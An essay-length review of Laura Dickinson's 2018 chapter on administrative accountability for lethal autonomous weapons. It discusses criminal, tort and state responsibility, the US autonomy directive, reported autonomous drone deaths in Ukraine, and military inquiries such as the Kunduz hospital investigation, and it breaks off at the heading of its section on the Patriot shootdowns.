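# Laura A. Dickinson's "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: The Overlooked Importance of Administrative Accountability"

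## The chapter and the problem it addresses

Laura A. Dickinson's "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: The Overlooked Importance of Administrative Accountability" (2018) is a work of legal scholarship about what should happen after a weapon with some power to select its own targets causes unlawful harm. Dickinson is a law professor at George Washington University, best known for her work on private military contractors, especially her 2011 book *Outsourcing War and Peace*, on how to hold hired firms accountable in war zones. She has also served as special counsel to the general counsel of the US Department of Defense.

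The manuscript dates from 2018. Oxford University Press published it on 27 September 2019 as chapter 4 (pages 69 to 98) of *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict*, edited by Ronald Alcala and Eric Talbot Jensen. Dickinson criticises the proposal for "war torts" (state liability for serious violations by autonomous weapons) made by Rebecca Crootof, who wrote the book's first chapter.

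Dickinson argues that the debate over autonomous weapons has looked for accountability in too few places. Scholars have mostly asked whether a court could convict somebody and, failing that, whether a victim or another state could bring a claim. Both approaches often fail, because criminal law usually requires an intent that nobody had and few courts can hear the civil claims. Armed forces already investigate incidents, discipline people without prosecuting them and change their own procedures afterwards. Dickinson calls these practices administrative accountability, and argues that the debate should include them and that governments should strengthen them. They work only if officials are willing to use them, and Dickinson writes in her conclusion that she does not consider administrative accountability a panacea.

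### The law and the weapons

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how parties may fight a war. Three of its principles come up constantly in arguments about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and aim only at the military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians.

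States must respect all of these rules, but only some breaches are war crimes, which are serious violations for which a court can punish an individual. A strike can therefore be unlawful without anyone having committed a crime. If no person or body answers for the strike in some other way, there is an accountability gap.

Dickinson takes her definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). An autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the pilot has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its guidance is sophisticated.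 A weapon that a supervisor can override is still autonomous if it would otherwise attack without further human input.

Others define autonomous weapons differently. Dickinson cites Human Rights Watch, which asks whether a human is "in the loop" (the weapon fires only on command), "on the loop" (a human can override it) or "out of the loop". She also cites the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, a weapon can become autonomous in practice when the human role is "vanishingly small", which fairly describes an operator who has a few seconds to veto a machine's choice. The disagreement continues, with Tan (2026) arguing in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department's terms need an update.

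### How a weapon can fail without anyone intending harm

Dickinson gives more space to the risk that an autonomous weapon will do something its operator did not intend than to many critics' doubt that a machine could ever apply a principle such as distinction. The risk remains even if a machine can. She relies here on *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 US directive, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). In the report, he assumes that lawful use is possible in at least some situations and examines the consequences of unintended behavior, which could include large numbers of civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces and the accidental escalation of a crisis.

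The harm a failure can cause depends partly on what the system does and where. Lethal systems are more dangerous than non-lethal ones, and a mistake undersea, with no civilians nearby, is less serious than the same mistake in a crowded city. The harm also depends on how long the failure lasts before a human can correct it. An operator who has to approve each shot can stop after the first bad one, but the operator of a fully autonomous weapon may not see the error in time to keep the weapon from repeating it.

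Complexity makes failures harder to foresee. Software that follows fixed rules can contain bugs, and its rules can interact with the surroundings in ways the designers did not expect. Failures are even harder to foresee with machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from large amounts of data, because people struggle to predict how it will classify an object. In war, an adversary is also always trying to cause failures, for instance by hacking. The Department of Defense directive also lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

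Scharre concludes that even very unlikely failures become "effectively inevitable" when forces operate complex systems in high-risk settings. His main examples are two incidents in 2003 in which the US Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft. They show that trained crews can kill people on their own side without anyone intending it, though two incidents are too few to establish how often such failures happen.

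### Six questions about accountability

After an incident like that, people usually call for accountability, but they may want different things: a trial, an apology, compensation, a change of policy. Dickinson sorts these out using a scheme from Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of US administrative law, who treats accountability as a relationship between parties and asks six questions about it. The table gives the answers for a criminal prosecution and for administrative accountability, largely as Dickinson describes them.

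| Mashaw's question | Criminal prosecution | Administrative accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Usually an individual | An individual, or an organisation in or working with the government |
| To whom? | The people or the state | Often the public, sometimes the victims |
| For what? | A crime | A suspected breach of the law of armed conflict, criminal or not |
| By what process? | A trial under strict procedures | Anything from a court-like hearing to an investigation or a committee report |
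| By what standard? | A high one, usually with proof of intent | A more flexible one |
| With what effect? | Prison, or in some cases a fine | Penalties for individuals, or reform of the organisation |

Autonomous weapons make it hard to say who is accountable for an attack. The weapon can directly cause the harm, but a machine cannot stand trial, lose rank or pay compensation, and Dickinson observes that it does not clearly qualify as a "who" at all. The soldier who was monitoring the weapon, the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander who approved its use all contributed, but none of them chose that particular target, so it is unclear whether any of them should answer for the attack.

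The main advantage of administrative accountability is that it can hold an organisation responsible. A criminal court normally needs a guilty individual before it can act, whereas an administrative inquiry can change how the organisation trains its crews or tests its weapons even if it never finds an individual culprit. Whether this is enough to count as accountability is a recurring question in the debate about the chapter.

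### Autonomous weapons in use

Some of the chapter's factual statements are no longer true. In the 2018 manuscript, Dickinson writes that "no such fully autonomous weapons are in operation" and that they "may still be decades away," depending on the definition. Even in 2018, this was hard to reconcile with the Pentagon definition she quotes, under which some weapons the chapter describes can count as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy finds enemy radars and dives into them by itself, and more than 30 countries use defensive systems, some of which will fire unless a human intervenes in time. Dickinson seems to have had in mind more sophisticated weapons that could exercise independent judgement across many kinds of target.

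Since then, reports from Ukraine have attributed deaths to autonomous drones. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported the earliest case, a 2024 test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described to the magazine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, ten quadcopters flew to the front line under AI control. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) places the attack near Bakhmut and reports that at least two soldiers died. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones had no video feed or other link to a human, and that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. The account rests largely on what Kokhanovskyy, who makes such drones, said at a press event.

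The second case, which the *New York Times* reported on 24 August 2026, has more physical evidence. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, a Russian drone heading for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July hit a wall and exploded short of its target, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties, all civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the newspaper's sources were Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI software, and could still read the unencrypted object-recognition code on it.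 According to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, the module is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. The attribution comes mostly from one side in the war, but hardware and code are better evidence than a manufacturer's recollection.

Whether this drone was fully autonomous, as the headlines call it, depends under the Pentagon's definition on what its operators had selected. If they gave it a type of object to look for, it was autonomous, because the current US directive does not accept a general class of targets as a human selection. If they had picked out those particular tanks, it was closer to a guided missile. By Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, the drone flew without any link to an operator, but a semi-autonomous missile can do that too.

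Either way, nobody appears to have selected the three people who died, which is the kind of case Dickinson is concerned with. The law can still judge someone's decision to send an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city, without a special theory about machines. The deaths make the problem she addresses more urgent than it looked in 2018, but they barely weaken her argument, which always covered semi-autonomous weapons too.

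### The US directive

Dickinson also writes that the Defense Department had adopted "a temporary ban on lethal, fully autonomous systems," but the 2012 directive never contained a ban. It allows three kinds of weapon to go through ordinary approval: semi-autonomous weapons; human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they do not select humans as targets; and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic attack, against equipment. Any other autonomous weapon, including a lethal one, can be permitted through a demanding process in which three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

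The idea of a temporary ban may go back to Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), in which the campaign read the directive as allowing only non-lethal fully autonomous systems for up to ten years, unless high-level officials waived the policy. The campaign acknowledged that this was not a pre-emptive ban. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* states that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Dickinson also refers to "meaningful human control," which is not the directive's language. The directive's own standard, which covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, is that the design must leave the people in charge "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

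The version now in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that phrase and the two-stage senior approval. Before development, the reviewers must verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input;
- the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
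- there are plans for realistic testing, and lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The exemptions are slightly wider and now include supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2023 waiver clause does not exclude the legal review from the waiver, as the 2012 clause did, but another paragraph requires the armed services to ensure that legal reviews take place.

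Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the department has used this process. Human Rights Watch (2023) knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review as of 2019. It reports that an official would not discuss individual systems when campaigners asked again in January 2023. Congress has since required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notification of any waiver. Procurement continues, and in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*.

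Both versions of the directive deal almost entirely with what must happen before a weapon goes into use. They require operators to take appropriate care and obey the law, but contain no procedure for deciding who is accountable after a weapon hits the wrong target. Dickinson suggests that the department write a separate directive for that purpose.

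## The legal argument: criminal law, tort law and state responsibility

An invented case helps show what each kind of law can and cannot do. An army launches an autonomous munition to search a stretch of road for enemy armoured vehicles. The software classifies a civilian bus as a troop carrier, and the munition dives into it and kills the passengers. Nobody intended to hit a bus or knowingly took a serious risk of hitting one. Someone may still have been careless, for example by not checking whether buses used the road, or everyone may have done their job properly.

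### Criminal law

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must usually show that the person acted "willfully", meaning intentionally or recklessly. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) quotes a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross that describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening." Ordinary negligence is not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally sets a higher bar, requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or was aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

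A programmer who deliberately sets an autonomous weapon to attack civilians clearly commits a war crime, and so does a commander who recklessly sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a city. The bus is a hard case because nobody intended to harm civilians or was reckless about harming them. Crootof points out that the result is the same whether a court treats the munition as an ordinary weapon or compares it to a soldier who has gone rogue. People who use a weapon are liable only if they intended or foresaw the harm, and people who send out a soldier who goes rogue are directly liable only if they ordered the crime or contributed to it.

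Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime without having intended it. The subordinate must have committed a crime, and the superior must have had effective control over the subordinate, known or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. Dickinson and Crootof both conclude that the doctrine does not apply when the "subordinate" is a munition, because a munition cannot intend anything and so cannot commit a crime.

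Crootof adds two more difficulties. A commander cannot punish a munition, and may be unable to stop one that reacts faster than a person can. A commander must also have had some warning to be held responsible. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry," and the general unpredictability of autonomous weapons cannot count as such a warning. If it did, commanders would always be on notice about their human soldiers, who are unpredictable too.

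Jens David Ohlin, a scholar of international criminal law, is more optimistic about what the law can do. As Dickinson describes his argument, command responsibility and related doctrines grew out of the Nuremberg trials, which dealt with harm done through a bureaucracy. Leaders were responsible because they controlled the bureaucracy, whatever each official was thinking, and they were still responsible for how officials used the discretion they had. Ohlin argues that a commander controls an autonomous weapon in much the same way, so the commander could be responsible for the bus strike even though the munition had no intent.

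Dickinson doubts that commanders have effective control over such weapons. She points to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which trained crews misunderstood what a complex system was doing. She also notes that Ohlin requires at least recklessness and admits the concept is unclear in current law.

Her point about recklessness is the stronger one. The Patriot incidents show that operators can lose control of a weapon in the moment, but a commander who cannot steer a munition can still decide whether and where to launch it, and how long it may search. That is not obviously less control than a minister has over thousands of officials. But the commander in the bus case was not reckless. If the commander had read reports of the munition mistaking buses for troop carriers and launched it over a busy road anyway, he or she could be directly guilty on Crootof's account, without any need for Ohlin's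 theory. The theory would matter most for senior officers who knew of the reports and controlled the unit but did not order that launch.

Another way to close the gap would be to make negligence enough for a war crimes conviction. This has some precedent. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently.

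Crootof opposes making careless accidents war crimes. She argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that, if commanders also had to answer for every careless one, every commander would be a war criminal. Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or seem to choose them for political reasons. Such a rule would also be hard to justify for autonomous weapons alone, since a careless artillery strike on the same bus would not be a war crime.

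But a careless act can still be a crime under a country's own law. US military law, for instance, punishes people who cause unlawful deaths through culpable negligence. Dickinson says little about such crimes, which fall between war crimes and administrative measures.

### Proposals to extend criminal responsibility

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that criminal law has always had this gap, so it is not a special problem of autonomous weapons. Bo describes his argument in a reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, nor does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. On this view, the munition's mistake about the bus is no different from a tank gunner's. The lack of a culprit counts against autonomous weapons only if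 they produce more such cases than human soldiers do, and Heller expects them to produce fewer because they should identify targets more accurately.

Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, agrees that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because people and AI increasingly select targets together, which makes their errors hard to separate, and because there are few statistics on human errors. Calling the bus strike a mistake can also hide the decisions people made about which training images to use, how to label them, how many errors to accept and whether to approve the munition for use.

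Bo proposes rethinking who counts as carrying out an attack, what state of mind a conviction requires and what counts as causing the harm. She expects the law to move from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, and towards punishing failures to supervise. In the bus case, a prosecutor might then ask whether a tester or commander could have foreseen that the software would confuse a bus with a troop carrier. Depending on how far the courts went, carelessness could be enough for a conviction.

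Bo's argument would not help if nobody could have foreseen the error, and she accepts that opaque software may make causation impossible to establish. She also warns against blaming the wrong person, as when people blamed pilots for some aviation accidents even though automated systems had taken over much of the control. Her argument is more a programme for reform than a finished rule, and she notes that nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system.

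Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose a more specific change. They write about software such as Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets for humans to approve, but their idea can be extended to the munition. They would treat the system as the commander's "digital subordinate." The commander would have to ensure that its designers had built and tested it properly, much as an officer ensures that soldiers are properly trained, and then monitor it and stop it if necessary. Any punishment would fall on the humans responsible. Scharf and Bazzy argue that negligence would be enough, because command responsibility covers superiors who "should have known" about a crime. They would also count operators, procurement officers and developers as commanders of a kind.

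Under this proposal, a commander who launched the munition without asking for its test results could face trial for the bus strike, and so could an official who bought it without proper testing. But even if the munition counts as a subordinate, it has committed no crime because it cannot intend to kill civilians, which was the original objection to using command responsibility. The analogy is also easier to accept for the systems that Scharf and Bazzy discuss, where a human approves each target and a prosecutor can examine that decision.

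Scholars also disagree about what a commander should have known. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the ICC statute and say that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them. Crootof relies on the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, under which commanders are not liable for failing to seek information until they have received some warning. The commander who never asked for test results might therefore be guilty under the ICC standard but not under the tribunal's.

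Scharf and Bazzy also suggest accessory liability. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, as an accessory to crimes committed during an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had provided weapons and support, knowing that the attackers were likely to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy would similarly hold people liable for knowingly deploying a "digital co-perpetrator" with known or reasonably foreseeable risks. But Katanga helped a group of people who meant to commit crimes, and there is no such group behind the bus strike. Scharf and Bazzy also reject strict criminal liability, which would punish people even if they had taken every care. Under their approach too, no one would be criminally liable for the strike if everyone involved with the munition had been careful.

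### State responsibility and war torts

A state is responsible under international law for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The armed forces are part of the state, so what they do in an armed conflict is attributable to it, even if a weapon behaves unpredictably. A state that commits a breach must stop the wrongful conduct, make reparation and, where appropriate, guarantee that it will not happen again.

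In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024), a Canadian national security lawyer and former army officer, relies on these rules and on command responsibility to argue that fears of an accountability gap are overblown. She would first ask whether the commander reasonably understood the munition, used it lawfully and for its intended purpose, and responded properly when it went wrong. She thinks existing law can deal with a commander who failed to do so. Her view seems optimistic if the commander was merely careless, because war crimes usually require intent or recklessness.

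West divides failures for which no human was at fault into malfunctions and errors. If the munition hit the bus because a fin unforeseeably broke, that is a malfunction. She sees no accountability gap there, because the same thing could happen with any weapon. If the software unforeseeably misclassified the bus as a troop carrier, that is an error. No individual is guilty, but the state chose to use a system that works on probabilities, so it must accept responsibility for the result.

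West makes a good case that the strike is attributable to the state, but it is less clear that it is a breach. She writes earlier in the paper that the lawfulness of an attack depends on the information available to the commander or operator at the time. If the commander reasonably believed that only military vehicles used the road, the state could argue that the deaths were a tragic accident and that it had broken no rule. The families would then have no claim under state responsibility, even if the state admitted that its munition had killed their relatives.

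Crootof wants to make state liability clearer and more useful. A tort in domestic law is a civil wrong for which the victim can seek compensation. She proposes a wartime equivalent, the "war tort", and would make states strictly liable for war torts involving their autonomous weapons. The bus passengers' families would not have to prove that someone had been careless, which could be nearly impossible with complex software. The state would pay because it decided to use the weapon, can afford the compensation and is best able to prevent another such strike.

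Crootof also thinks states might accept responsibility more readily if doing so did not sound like confessing to a crime. One of her examples is Iran Air Flight 655, which the US warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had labelled the plane a fighter, and the crew had authorised the system to fire. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It never admitted fault. The case suggests that a state will sometimes pay if it can avoid blame, but the settlement came eight years after the deaths and only after another government had sued.

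Dickinson finds it unclear what war torts would add, because states are already responsible for violations that are not crimes. Crootof describes her proposal as mostly a clarification of existing law. In the bus case, strict liability would help the families a great deal if it meant that a state could no longer plead a reasonable mistake, but much less if they still had to show in the ordinary way that the strike was a violation. The international lawyer Michael Reisman, whom Crootof quotes, would avoid this problem by making states compensate civilians even for lawful attacks.

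Dickinson's practical objections are harder to answer. Few international courts could hear such a claim. The International Court of Justice has limited jurisdiction, and only states can bring cases there, which they are often reluctant to do. The families would have to persuade their government to sue, and if their own state had carried out the attack, they might find no government willing to do so. In domestic courts, judges might be unable to enforce the relevant international law, or the government and its contractors might be immune.

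These are failures of enforcement, whereas criminal law has a gap in its doctrine. A prosecutor could not convict anyone for the bus strike under the ordinary law of war crimes, because nobody had the required state of mind. The state may be responsible for the strike, but the families may have nowhere to bring a claim. Neither a new definition of war crimes nor a new court would solve both problems.

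Dickinson blurs this difference in her conclusion, where she writes that criminal and tort law may both be unavailable "as a matter of substantive doctrine" if nobody acted intentionally or negligently. But strict liability does not require negligence, as she acknowledges earlier in the chapter.

States can also pay victims without going to court. According to figures that Crootof cites, the United States paid about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007 to injured civilians and the families of those killed in Afghanistan and Iraq. Voluntary payments can help a family, but a state can make them without explaining what happened or accepting responsibility.

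### A duty to act on lesser breaches

Dickinson also argues that existing treaties can be read to require some administrative accountability. The parties to the Geneva Conventions undertake to respect them and to ensure respect for them. Article 146 of the Fourth Convention, on the protection of civilians, requires states to search for and try people suspected of grave breaches, and to suppress all other acts contrary to the Convention. In its 1958 commentary, the ICRC included administrative and disciplinary measures among the ways to suppress such acts.

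Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, is more specific. States must require commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. A commander who learns that subordinates have committed a breach must start disciplinary or penal action "where appropriate." Dickinson points out that the article does not distinguish between war crimes and other breaches.

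The texts partly support Dickinson. Both articles cover more than war crimes and allow for discipline. The ICRC commentary on the meaning of "willfully", which Crootof quotes, also supports her. It describes a failure to take necessary precautions as negligence "punishable at least by disciplinary sanctions," which fits an officer who never checked whether buses used the road.

However, Article 146 may not cover the bus strike. It concerns acts contrary to the Fourth Convention, which mainly protects civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power. The detailed rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack are in Additional Protocol I and in customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding. A strike on a bus in enemy territory could break those rules without being contrary to the Convention.

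Article 87 avoids this difficulty because it also covers breaches of the Protocol. But the duty to discipline applies to breaches by subordinates and other people under the commander's control. A commander might therefore have to discipline a careless crew that failed to take the required precautions, but would have nobody to discipline if everyone was careful and the software failed. Neither article expressly requires the wider reforms that Dickinson includes in administrative accountability, such as better testing, though the duty to prevent breaches gives some support for them.

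The argument is weaker for states outside the Protocol, including the United States and Israel. Dickinson writes that many of the Protocol's provisions have arguably become customary law, but she does not show that Article 87 is one of them. West describes a customary duty on commanders to investigate and punish violations by their subordinates, but the ICRC rule she quotes is about war crimes. Dickinson's claim that the treaties "could be read" to require administrative accountability is therefore better supported than her claim that such a duty "can fairly be derived" from the Geneva Conventions.

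State responsibility may be a better legal basis for reform than either article. Lawyers widely accept its main rules as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the Protocol, and those rules can require a state to guarantee that it will not repeat a breach. If the bus strike was a breach, the state might have to fix the software, retrain its crews or withdraw the munition. It would have to find out why the munition hit the bus before it could know which of these was necessary. West denies that there is an accountability gap, but she comes close to Dickinson here by recommending that military units have procedures to report, investigate and punish unlawful uses of AI. International law leaves the form of those procedures largely to each state.

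## Military procedures and the two incidents the chapter relies on

Even when no court can convict anyone for a strike like the one on the bus, the armed forces can find out what happened, discipline people and change how they work. Dickinson's main examples of this administrative accountability are a 2015 US airstrike on an Afghan hospital and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and only the second involved a weapon with any autonomy.

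### The steps in the US system

The process starts with a duty to report. Under the Defense Department directive that Dickinson cites, from 2006, US forces must report any possible, suspected or alleged violation of the law of armed conflict if there is credible information about it, whether or not it could be a war crime. The department replaced that directive in 2020 with Directive 2311.01, which keeps the duty to report. Each armed service has its own rules for what comes next. In the Army, a case usually goes through these steps:

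1. The responsible commander holds a commander's inquiry, a review of the reasonably available evidence to see whether the allegation is credible.
2. If that leaves questions open, a commander, usually of a battalion or a larger unit, can order an AR 15-6 investigation. An officer who had no part in the incident gathers the facts, mostly from sworn statements and routine reports, and recommends what to do.
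3. If credible evidence of a war crime turns up at any point, the commander must pass the case to military or civilian prosecutors.
4. If not, the commander can do nothing, take corrective measures against individuals or impose non-judicial punishment.
5. Commanders or civilian officials can also change training, equipment or procedures.

Corrective measures include counselling, extra training and letters of reprimand. The military can also reassign people, discharge them or hold them financially liable for their negligence, and these measures can end a career. Non-judicial punishment is a more serious step, but short of a court martial. It can mean extra duties, loss of rank or pay, or a period in custody.

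On 17 April 2002, two American F-16 pilots were involved in a bombing near Tarnak Farms, Afghanistan, that killed four Canadian soldiers and injured eight. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots*, Lt. Gen. Bruce Carlson decided not to send either pilot to trial, and gave the lead pilot, Maj. William Umbach, a letter of reprimand for failures of leadership. Carlson found the other pilot, Maj. Harry Schmidt, guilty of dereliction of duty for disregarding a direct order. Schmidt received a reprimand and lost $5,672 in pay, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*.

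That is a light penalty for four deaths, and Schmidt was easy to punish because he had disobeyed an order. If an autonomous munition hits a bus and everyone involved has followed the rules, a commander has no comparable misconduct to punish. Only the fifth step is then of much use, and its procedure is the least defined. Inspectors general and civilian advisory committees can examine an incident and recommend reforms, but Dickinson acknowledges that the number of overlapping bodies is confusing and that much depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

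### Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

Other countries have similar arrangements, which Dickinson describes using a survey by Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict. Schmitt distinguishes administrative inquiries from criminal ones by their purpose, which is to establish facts rather than prepare a prosecution. The table gives the procedures as Dickinson described them in 2018. Some of the rules were already old, including an Australian manual from 2006.

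| Country | Basic inquiry | More formal inquiry | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commander's inquiry | AR 15-6 investigation (Army) | Civilian advisory committees can study the same incident |
| Canada | Summary Investigation, on any matter within a commander's responsibility | Board of Inquiry, with at least two officers | Boards also examine accidents that kill or seriously injure people |
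| Australia | Quick Assessment, to decide whether to go further | Several kinds, up to a Board or Commission of Inquiry | Boards and commissions can compel some civilians to testify and generally sit in public |
| United Kingdom | Service Inquiry | Commission set up by a minister | Commissions sit outside the military system |

The four systems differ most in how open they are and in what triggers an investigation. An Australian board generally works in public, unlike the American investigation of the hospital strike. A Canadian board can investigate a fatal accident even if no one suspects a breach of the law of armed conflict, which would be useful when a weapon fails and the cause is not yet known.

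### The strike on the Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires on it with heavy guns, attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital. The attack killed 24 patients, 14 staff members and 4 others caring for patients. The crew was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners and meant to hit an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away.

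Gen. John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, ordered an AR 15-6 investigation. According to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), three generals from outside Afghanistan led it, with the help of more than a dozen specialists. They visited the hospital, interviewed over 65 witnesses and collected more than 3,000 pages of evidence.

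They found a long chain of errors, which Dickinson summarises. The gunship took off early, before its crew had received the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. Its video link failed, so senior commanders could not see what the crew saw. Insurgents fired at the aircraft, which disrupted the alignment of its targeting system. Troops on the ground confirmed the target although they could not see it. Officers who had both the list and the hospital's coordinates approved the strike because they did not notice that the two matched. MSF staff contacted the US military during the attack, but the attack did not stop at once.

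Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigation did not find a war crime, because nobody involved knew that the building was a hospital. U.S. Central Command explained that the term war crimes is "typically reserved for intentional acts," but recklessness can also be enough for many war crimes. Confirming a target that troops cannot see might be reckless, depending on what else they knew. The command did not discuss that possibility in its public summary. Some human rights organisations argued that there had been war crimes and that prosecutors should have taken up the case.

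Gen. Joseph Votel, by then the head of Central Command, told reporters that sixteen service members had faced some form of discipline (Garamone 2016, *Centcom Commander*). One was a general. The command's list of measures includes suspension or removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining, and three members of the aircrew had to go before boards that reviewed their certification to fly. It does not include loss of rank or pay. Judging by that list, Maj. Schmidt received a heavier kind of punishment for disobeying an order than anyone did for Kunduz, where ten times as many people died. The difference is consistent if discipline depends on how badly a person behaved, but it is hard to explain to the families of those killed.

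The reforms are better evidence for Dickinson's argument. By the end of November 2015, more than 9,000 personnel had taken extra training on the rules of engagement and related guidance. Commanders checked the coordinates of MSF's facilities and similar sites, and aircraft systems in Afghanistan now held the list of protected sites before take-off, so a crew that left early would still have it. MSF received contact details for reaching the US command centre directly. Ash Carter, the defense secretary, then ordered a wider review of training, rules of engagement and command systems across the armed forces. Several of these changes correspond closely to errors the investigators had found, and a criminal trial of the aircrew would not have produced these changes. The command reported what it had changed but gave no figures on whether strikes on protected sites became rarer.

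The United States also made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Unlike discipline and retraining, these payments helped the victims.

### Fidell's criticism

Carter (2016), in *Statement by Secretary of Defense Ash Carter on the Kunduz Investigation Report*, called the investigation "thorough and transparent." It was thorough, but much of the evidence was classified, and the military removed the names of those involved from the published report. Doctors Without Borders (2016) had a two-hour spoken briefing the day before the report went online, but saw the report itself only when it was published, almost seven months after the attack. It said many questions were still unanswered.

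In a *New York Times* article that Dickinson discusses, Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, criticised the investigation for being closed to the public. He would have preferred a court of inquiry, a more formal body that US military law already provides for, which could have heard much of the evidence in public and closed only for classified material. He also thought that commanders should not decide whether a case goes to court martial. Campbell had ordered the investigation, approved its findings and decided how to discipline most of the people involved, many of them under his own command.

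Dickinson replies that Fidell is trying to improve administrative accountability rather than reject it. She agrees with much of what he says, and in her conclusion she calls reforms to make these procedures more transparent and independent "necessary." Her reading fits his proposal for a court of inquiry, which is also a way of finding facts. It fits less well with his other proposal, about who decides whether to prosecute crimes. If a commander can choose between a reprimand and a trial, administrative measures may become a way to avoid the trial. Fidell's proposal would guard against this, but a better administrative inquiry might not.

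### What Kunduz can show about autonomous weapons

People chose, confirmed and approved the target at Kunduz. The case shows that a military can find a breach of the law of armed conflict, decide that it was not a war crime and still act on the breach. Dickinson wants this kind of response for autonomous weapons, and some of the same failures could happen with them. For example, a crew could launch an autonomous munition without an up-to-date list of protected sites, and loading the list in advance would be just as good a remedy.

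The Kunduz investigators learned what went wrong partly by asking people what they had seen and believed. If software had mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, they could not have interviewed it. They would have needed its logs, its sensor data and probably the manufacturer's help, and even then they might not have been able to explain the mistake. Kunduz therefore doesn't show whether an AR 15-6 investigation could explain a software error, or what discipline would look like if there were far fewer human errors, or none. The Patriot shootdowns are a closer match for the question about discipline.

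### The Patriot shootdowns

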